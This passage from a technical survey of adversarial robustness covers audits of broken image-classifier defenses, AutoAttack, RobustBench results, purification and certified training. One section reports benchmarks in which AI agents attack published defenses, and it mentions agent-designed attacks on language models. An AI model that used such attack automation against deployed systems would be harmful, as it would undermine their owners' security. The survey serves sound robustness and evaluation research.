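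The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. A common mistake was to have the attack maximise the wrong quantity. Some designers chose a loss that could reach its maximum without the model making an error, so even a perfect search might fail. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, again because the training attack was too weak.

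Even deliberate gradient masking had returned in one of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image alters which outputs are largest, and the model's predictions change so erratically that the gradient is useless.

Breaking a defense takes considerable work, so Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, looked for a way to expose a bad evaluation without having to find the better attack. Their test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the designers' attack can find it:

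1. Take a test image and the defended network, and remove the network's last layer.
2. Create many random variants of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart without error. Every variant at the limit is now an adversarial example for the new model.
4. Run the designers' attack on this model, and repeat for many images. An attack that succeeds on fewer than 95% of them fails the test.

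Failing the test shows that a defense's evaluation could not have distinguished a weak defense from a strong one, but it doesn't prove that the defense is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding a mistake in a proof: the theorem may still be true, but the reason to believe it is gone.

They applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven. Nobody had yet broken the other two, so they were a fair trial of whether the test could predict breaks. In one, the designers' attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let part of the network keep readjusting itself during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the attack steps from 20 to 75 reduced accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second was a detector that its designers had tested with an attack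 that ignored the detector. Its accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

The test also missed two bad evaluations. In one, the designers aimed their attack away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this because the model it builds starts out with every answer right. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing found them more than 75% of the time.

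The three audits cover 28 distinct defenses rather than 35, because six of the thirteen in the 2022 study had appeared in the 2020 study and thermometer encoding had appeared in the 2018 one. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that, among defenses without proofs, only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time.

### What automation has changed

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning by hand. Researchers have since automated part of the work.

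Some defenses fail even without an adaptive attack. One that Zimmermann and colleagues examined had 32.32% accuracy under its designers' version of PGD. Two attacks from AutoAttack, a collection that sets its own parameters, reduced the accuracy to 8.16% and 0.71% respectively. A standard test like this catches careless evaluations with little effort, but it may miss the weakness of an unusual defense.

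AI agents could in principle supply the missing adaptation. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of published image defenses for language models to attack. They searched hundreds of thousands of papers and ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 of them. Most of the other code was no longer easy to run. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course that reimplements published ideas in clean, simple code. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the budget. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them falls below half its clean accuracy.

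In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded on 11 of the 51 defenses. Of the 40 it failed on, it never got the model running in a usable form for 20 and could not obtain a gradient for nine more. For another nine, the gradient it obtained was not useful, and for the last two, a single attack step worked but a many-step attack did not. When obfuscated gradients were the problem, the agent never found the right fix, although the audit had published three in 2018. Giving the agents the paper that had already broken a defense did not help much.

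Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented an updated version that July with higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published implementations and 79% of the course exercises, and the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. The gap between the two sets suggests that many published defenses still withstood the agents more because of their messy code than because of their ideas.

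The benchmark behind the 37% compares accuracy under attack with clean accuracy, not with the accuracy the designers claimed. By that measure, cascade adversarial training would count as broken at the 16% accuracy its designers honestly reported. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would narrowly avoid this, with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack against a threshold of 43.57%. The benchmark includes a few adversarially trained models, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack does not definitively break a defense, since they may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings.

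The clearest change is that designers can now afford to have an agent attack their defense before they publish it. An attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in the March tests. A failed attempt is still weak evidence that the defense is robust, as with any other failed attack. The scores are probably out of date, since agents have improved a good deal since mid-2025. In *Claudini*, a 2026 study of attacks on language models, AI agents working without human help devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones.

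## Later adversarially trained models and the RobustBench leaderboard

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of models that supposedly resisted adversarial examples, but each model's designers had tested it in their own way. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested 49 of these models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for every model but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

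### What AutoAttack runs

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that fix common causes of failure. One problem is the step size, which evaluators normally have to choose. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts it during the attack. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, these come after 22, 41 and 57 steps, then at shorter intervals. The attack halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

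The other problem is the loss itself. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a network's raw scores are very large, this probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. A designer could multiply every score by 1,000, which changes none of the model's answers, and the attack would stop working. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

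DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 8 and the next two score 6 and 3, the DLR is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.4. It becomes positive only when the model gives a wrong answer.

The loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss.

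AutoAttack first runs APGD with cross-entropy, then with a version of DLR that targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, rather than the most damaging change within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, not gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the other three.

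An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because any one attack can fail badly. One network's accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with DLR. On k-Winners-Take-All, the defense with deliberately erratic gradients, FAB failed on every image the model had classified correctly, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

AutoAttack made results comparable because its users have nothing to tune, so designers can't weaken it by choosing a poor step size or stopping early. It takes about as much computation as the evaluations they were already running. If two models differ by three points under AutoAttack, the difference probably comes from the models, whereas before it could easily have come from the attacks. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test, since a fixed attack is not adaptive.

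### The leaderboard's rules

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack and limited entry to the kinds of model on which it works well. The rules exclude models whose gradients are zero by design, models that use randomness in their answers, and models that run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image. Most of the obfuscated defenses in the 2018 audit would have broken at least one of these rules. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard against some good defenses, and they plan to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds.

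Designers must also have a public paper and give the organisers the model's weights, which can otherwise stay private. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can list a model temporarily without its weights, but they mark its score as unverified and may remove the model later.

A model can follow all the rules and still have a weakness that AutoAttack misses. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, listed in a separate column, which is the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other attack has produced. AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since an attack that doesn't use gradients should lower it very little further. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing k-Winners-Take-All. Its designers had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy, but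 AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

Comparing each network's AutoAttack accuracy with its best known accuracy shows where AutoAttack can be trusted. In the April 2026 version of RobustBench, designers had run an additional attack on eleven ordinary adversarially trained networks, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Five other entries have a best known accuracy more than 0.3 points below their AutoAttack score, and all five contain an unusual component. A network with a proof of robustness provides independent evidence, since the proof guarantees 32.24% accuracy and AutoAttack leaves 32.64%. For most entries, though, the two figures agree only because nobody has reported another attack.

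### From 44% to 74%

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by almost 30 points since PGD training. These entries from the leaderboard show the main steps:

| What was new | Year | Additional images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES loss | 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Unlabelled photographs | 2019 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
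| Weight perturbation | 2020 | real | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| Larger network, tuned recipe | 2020 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Generated images | 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Better image generator | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Better balance of network and data | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All of these are still adversarial training. The changes are to the loss, the data and the size of the network.

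**The TRADES loss.** PGD training asks the network to give the right answer on attacked images, and never shows it the originals. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed a loss with two parts in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. This term penalises the network if an attack can change its output, whether or not that output was correct. The number β sets how much stability matters compared with accuracy.

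Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked version. The first part of the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), about 0.23, which with β = 5 contributes 1.13. Almost all of the loss comes from the change in the output. If the network gave 0.6 on both images, the second part would be zero and the total 0.51. The loss therefore favours a network that is less confident but whose output changes less under attack. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust models were indeed underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied.

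The TRADES model gained nine points of robust accuracy over PGD training and lost about two points of clean accuracy, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (slightly below 8/255). The TRADES paper reported 56.43% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 53.08%, so most of the reported robustness remained.

A larger β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but the effect depends on the network. In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied β from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. As β increased, clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%.

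Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, computes the update there, and then undoes the shift. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and such weights tend to do better on new images. Without additional data, the method reached 56.17% robust accuracy on the same architecture as the TRADES model, a gain of about three points. With additional photographs it reached 60.04%, against 59.53% for the earlier model that used such data. The smaller gain makes sense if weight perturbation and additional data both mainly reduce overfitting, in which a network learns its training images too specifically.

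More training images help with overfitting, which is a serious problem here because a network has to learn the right answer for a whole box around each image, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. One architecture, WideResNet-70-16, reached 57.14% without additional images, 64.20% with one million synthetic images, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. Other details of the training changed too, but the last result suggests that the quality of the images can matter more than their number.

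These synthetic images come from generative models, mostly diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. RobustBench doesn't class them as extra data. Wu and colleagues tested their value by training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only real CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Removing the real images from that mixture barely changed the results, which were 94.41% and 73.56%.

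Larger networks also improved robustness. In one set of models trained with a million synthetic images each, robust accuracy rose from 56.66% for a small network to 60.73% for a medium one and 64.20% for a large one. Mądry and colleagues had gained far less from a wider network, perhaps because they had too little data to make use of it.

The ten entries with the highest AutoAttack scores average 93.65% on unaltered images, according to *VanillaBench*, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

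### What the scaling laws predict

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% by first working out how to divide a computing budget between the network and its data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and repeated this with images of different quality. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

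L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The remaining letters are constants estimated from the experiments (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES), and B and E also depend on image quality. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain however large both became.

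Training compute is roughly proportional to the network size N times the number of images D, so for a given amount of compute one can find the N and D that minimise the loss. With high-quality images, the best N grew as the 0.48 power of compute and the best D as the 0.52 power. With 100 times as much compute, the network should therefore be about 9 times larger and trained on about 11 times as many images.

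By this standard, the previous record holder's network was too large for its data. With the same training budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best model used a larger network, 300 million distinct synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The same formula predicts that progress will level off at around 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. The exact figure deserves little confidence because it extrapolates to about a billion times the computation that the paper's best model needed. Still, the estimate shows that more computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem with current methods.

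To investigate why robust accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Assuming the people would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model.

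This is a problem for the benchmark, because an 8/255 budget is supposed to be too small to change what an image shows. Against a strong model, the attack seems to find changes that are meaningful to people too. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because only images the model had got wrong could be removed. The human limit is also a rough estimate, since the three people were members of the research team and made some mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images.

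### Has anyone overtaken 73.71%?

The model with 73.71% was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. *VanillaBench*, published that July, took 98 robust models from this part of the leaderboard, and none was newer than 2024.

Wu and colleagues claim a higher score of 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy, for their largest vision transformer. (One of their tables gives 74.94%.) They trained it for 10,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images. These were fewer and lower in quality than the images used for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, so the type of network may explain part of the improvement. The model was not on the April 2026 leaderboard, and the score comes from its designers' own test. The score is plausible because the network is a standard one, trained with TRADES, with no added component likely to mask gradients.

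Researchers are still refining the same approach. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations to guide adversarial training, in addition to using its images, and reports gains in clean and robust accuracy.

### Components added to a trained model

Training on hundreds of millions of images is expensive, so it is tempting to take a robust model that someone else has trained and add something to it. Several leaderboard entries do this. Their scores are easy to interpret because the original model is usually on the leaderboard as well:

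| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, adding the component appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack but made the model less robust under the best known attack.

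When a value passing between the network's layers is close to its average over the training data, MeanSparse replaces it with that average. This is meant to remove small variations that carry little useful information but that an attacker could exploit. But it also makes the output flat near the average, so the gradient there is zero, as in the staircase example. The successful attack combined APGD with BPDA from the 2018 audit. AutoAttack's warning did not flag either model, probably because only part of the gradient was missing. *VanillaBench* still lists the larger MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%, because it uses the AutoAttack scores.

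The neural-ODE defense passes the network's internal representation of an image through a differential equation before classifying it. Its designers chose an equation whose solutions settle at stable points, so that the representations of an image and its attacked version should end up in the same place. They built the defense on a WideResNet-70-16 trained with additional real images. The leaderboard entry that fits this base model has 66.56% robust accuracy. Evaluators got the defense's 64.20% figure by combining AutoAttack with adversarial examples made on the original model, without the equation. Those examples lowered robust accuracy by seven points more than the direct attacks had, a classic sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack's warning did flag this model.

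MixedNUTS also adds to a trained model, but its score held up. It combines a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one by mixing their output probabilities. This can work because a robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's class scores to widen this confidence gap, so the robust network dominates when its confidence is high and the accurate network has more influence otherwise. Neither network needs further training.

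MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 70.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or 69.71% under an adaptive version that its designers ran themselves. Its robust half is a large network trained with 50 million synthetic images. Leaderboard models of that kind have about 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% to 71.1% robust accuracy, so mixing gained about two points of clean accuracy and lost about one point of robust accuracy. Because MixedNUTS never depended on being more robust than the network inside it, it had no inflated robustness gain that a better attack could remove.

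### Diffusion purification

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to clean the attacker's changes out of the image first, as PixelDefend did. The version that attracted most interest uses a diffusion model:

1. Add random noise to the image, enough to drown out the attacker's small changes but not the main shapes.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise step by step, which produces a similar image of the kind it learned from.
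3. Give this new image to an ordinary classifier.

The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the method does not depend on any particular attack. However, every classification requires a lot of computation, because removing the noise can take about a hundred passes through a large network. The method also uses fresh random noise each time, so RobustBench's rules exclude it.

An evaluator attacking a diffusion-based purification defense has to compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and average them over many random runs. This is easy to do badly. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known of these defenses, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, and reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked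 it using PGD with averaged gradients and measured about 47%.

The remaining 47% is close to what PGD training achieved in 2017 with one pass through the network per image, and it is more than 20 points below the best adversarially trained models of 2023.

Earlier purifiers had lost even more. Croce and Hein tested JEM, a classifier that also estimates how probable an image is and can use that estimate to adjust the image before classifying it. Its designers reported 19.8% robust accuracy without adjustment and 47.6% with ten steps of it. A version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness reduced these figures to 6.36% and 9.92%, so the adjustment added at most a few points rather than almost 28. Another defense, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, well below what PGD training alone achieves, even though its designers had combined it with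 adversarial training.

Some newer work on purification repeats the mistake. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a cleaning step whose code blocks gradients from reaching the attacker, and credits this with a significant increase in white-box robust accuracy. But a white-box attacker can rewrite that step to let gradients through, or bypass it with BPDA.

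## Training networks with provable bounds

Certified training produces networks that a program can prove robust on many inputs, meaning that no permitted change to those inputs alters the network's answer. Robustness on these inputs does not have to be inferred from failed attacks.

### What a certificate asserts

The margin is the score of the class the network chooses for an image x minus the highest other score. A certificate for an ℓ∞ budget ε proves that this margin stays above zero throughout the box of images whose pixels each differ from x by at most ε, so the network gives the same answer for all of them.

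An attacker looks for a point in that box where the margin is zero or less. If the proof is correct, no such point exists, so a later attack that found one would expose an error in the proof or in the program that computed it.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks, that a confidently wrong model can have a certificate for its wrong answer. A network that calls every image a frog would have a certificate for every image in CIFAR-10, at any perturbation budget. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that have a certificate and are classified correctly, which gives this network a certified accuracy of 10%.

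A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, but may take impractically long. An incomplete verifier is faster because it only computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the verifier certifies the image. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and the network may or may not be robust around that image.

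### Convex relaxation

A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Verification is hard because some units' inputs can be either positive or negative within the perturbation budget, and each such unit can double the number of cases to check. A hundred of them give up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and its margin is h₂ − h₁. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 1.0, so the margin is 0.8.

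With ε = 0.2, x₁ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so only h₁ needs two cases:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is above 0.8.

The true minimum is therefore 0.4, and the network is robust at this input.

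Convex relaxation avoids the separate cases by replacing each undecided ReLU with a simpler region that contains its graph. Here x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so h₁ runs from 0 to 0.6. The straight line joining these two endpoints is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15, and h₁ never rises above it. Putting the line in place of h₁ gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.30, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2. This is lower than the true minimum of 0.4 but still positive, so the proof holds.

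In 2018 Wong and Kolter used a relaxation of this kind to train networks, choosing weights that keep the loss low even at the worst point of the relaxed region. Raghunathan and colleagues published a different relaxation the same year, based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. Researchers still use small networks trained with it to test verifiers. One test network in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), for example, was trained with this method and has a single hidden layer of 500 units.

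Training on a relaxation differs from adversarial training in the direction of its error. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out the relationship as

loss under an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss under a relaxation

Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, but this loss can also become small because the attack has stopped working, as with Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network. A provable upper bound on the worst-case loss can't be small unless the true worst-case loss is small too, so gradient masking cannot make a network look certified.

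### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a much cruder relaxation. It keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit and passes these through the network one layer at a time. It is easiest to write with a centre c and a radius r for each value, so that the value lies between c − r and c + r. A layer that computes Wx + b turns them into

c′ = Wc + b  and  r′ = |W|r

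where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. The absolute values are there because a negative weight reverses an interval but doesn't shrink it. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it can be applied directly to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

In the example with ε = 0.1, the two inputs to the hidden layer have centres 0.2 and 1.0, and both have radius 0.2. So h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

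| ε | h₁ | h₂ | Interval bound | Convex relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

At ε = 0.2 the interval bound is zero, so it does not prove robustness, although the network is robust there. The bound is too low because it combines the maximum of h₁, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.8, with the minimum of h₂, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.4. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same x₁. In deeper networks this error builds up from layer to layer.

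Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks than training with looser ones. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. The first is that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to optimise. The second is that interval training changes the network, favouring weights for which the intervals are nearly exact. The intervals in the table are loose for the particular weights used there, and training can choose others. But interval training also steers away from the many accurate networks whose interval bounds are loose, which probably accounts for much of the lost clean accuracy.

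### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, combines the two kinds of bound. It uses intervals, which are quick to compute, for the hidden units, then works backwards from the margin to the input with straight-line bounds like the one above. On the example at ε = 0.2, it would give a bound of 0.30. Training relies on this tighter bound at first, when pure interval bounds are very loose and make training unstable. It can shift towards intervals later.

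The certified network on RobustBench is a CROWN-IBP model with 44.73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which differ by only 0.4 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images, so both the proof method and the attack are nearly exact for this network.

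Adversarially trained networks are much harder to verify. Melis and colleagues trained one with PGD that had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack at the same budget. They then gave a leading complete verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten, though the network may well be robust on many of them. A narrow gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack therefore shows that training has made the network easy to analyse, but the network may still have low robustness.

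Training for provable bounds greatly reduces accuracy. The CROWN-IBP network correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images, barely more than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' uncertified network gets right under AutoAttack. The uncertified network would be the better choice for most purposes, unless a wrong answer under attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### Certified training since 2020

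Newer methods mix interval bounds with attacks. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted sum of the loss on PGD examples and the interval loss. CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher". Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT imitates the teacher's output probabilities instead. Its loss is

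(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α · interval loss

where KL is the same divergence that TRADES uses. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, reducing α steadily raised clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy rose too at first, then collapsed once the interval term became too weak to keep the network provable.

These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. That doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier computes them after training. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with a different network trained for each ℓ∞ budget:

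| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, re-tuned | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the mixed methods add about nine points of certified accuracy and at least 11 points of clean accuracy to plain IBP. At 8/255, they add roughly half a point of certified accuracy and several points of clean accuracy. Differences of half a point between methods deserve little weight, because CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80% instead of 64.60% when Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher and settings.

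Zimmermann and colleagues observed in 2022 that certified defenses were less robust than adversarial training, and they still are. The best certified accuracy in the table at 8/255 is 40.39%, 33 points below the 73.71% of the leading adversarially trained network. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the true gap could be much smaller. For AD-CERT, though, the certified bound is close to the true robust accuracy, since AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to 36.69% at 8/255, less than a point above what the verifier proved.

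### Lipschitz-constrained networks

SortNet, the best network in the table at 8/255, takes a different approach, limiting how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves by more than L times the distance its input moves. Most of this work uses ℓ2 distance, for which the certificate is

certified radius = margin / (L√2)

The √2 appears because moving the list of scores by a distance of 1 can change the difference between any two scores by at most √2. Once L is known, certifying an image takes a single pass through the network.

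In the two-input example, the weight matrix stretches every input change by a factor of √2, and the ReLUs never stretch it further, so L = √2. The certified radius is 0.8 / (√2 × √2) = 0.4. The nearest point where the margin disappears is (0.6, 0), which is 0.4 away, so no larger radius could be certified.

The result is exact because this matrix stretches all directions equally, which most trained matrices don't do. The usual bound on L is the product of each layer's largest stretch. If each of 20 layers can stretch some direction threefold, the bound is about 3.5 billion. A real change to the input would rarely line up with the direction each layer stretches most, so the bound is valid but too loose to be useful.

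Designers therefore build networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths and have L = 1. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty to the loss, which makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Others learn unconstrained numbers and use a fixed formula to convert them into a matrix that satisfies the constraint. A third group changes the optimiser so that every training step goes from one orthogonal matrix to another.

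Certification requires a large margin as well as a small L, so the training loss penalises margins below L√2 · ε. One method, GloRo, does this by adding an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus L√2 · ε. An image is certified at radius ε exactly when the highest-scoring real class outscores the artificial one.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness without a known Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

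These networks used to gain little from extra size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, attribute this largely to the cost of keeping matrices orthogonal. Their optimiser moves directly between orthogonal matrices using a cheap approximation, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image using learned weights, with simple shifts, which preserve lengths automatically. On CIFAR-10, they compare LipNeXt with two earlier designs, AOL and BRONet, the latter from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025):

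| Network | Generated images | Clean | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 72/255 | ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The last three columns are certified accuracies. Generated images help here for the same reason they help in adversarial training. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without generated images, clean accuracy improved but certified accuracy fell, a sign of overfitting.

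On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion weights reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, reaches 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for the earlier Lipschitz network it was compared against.

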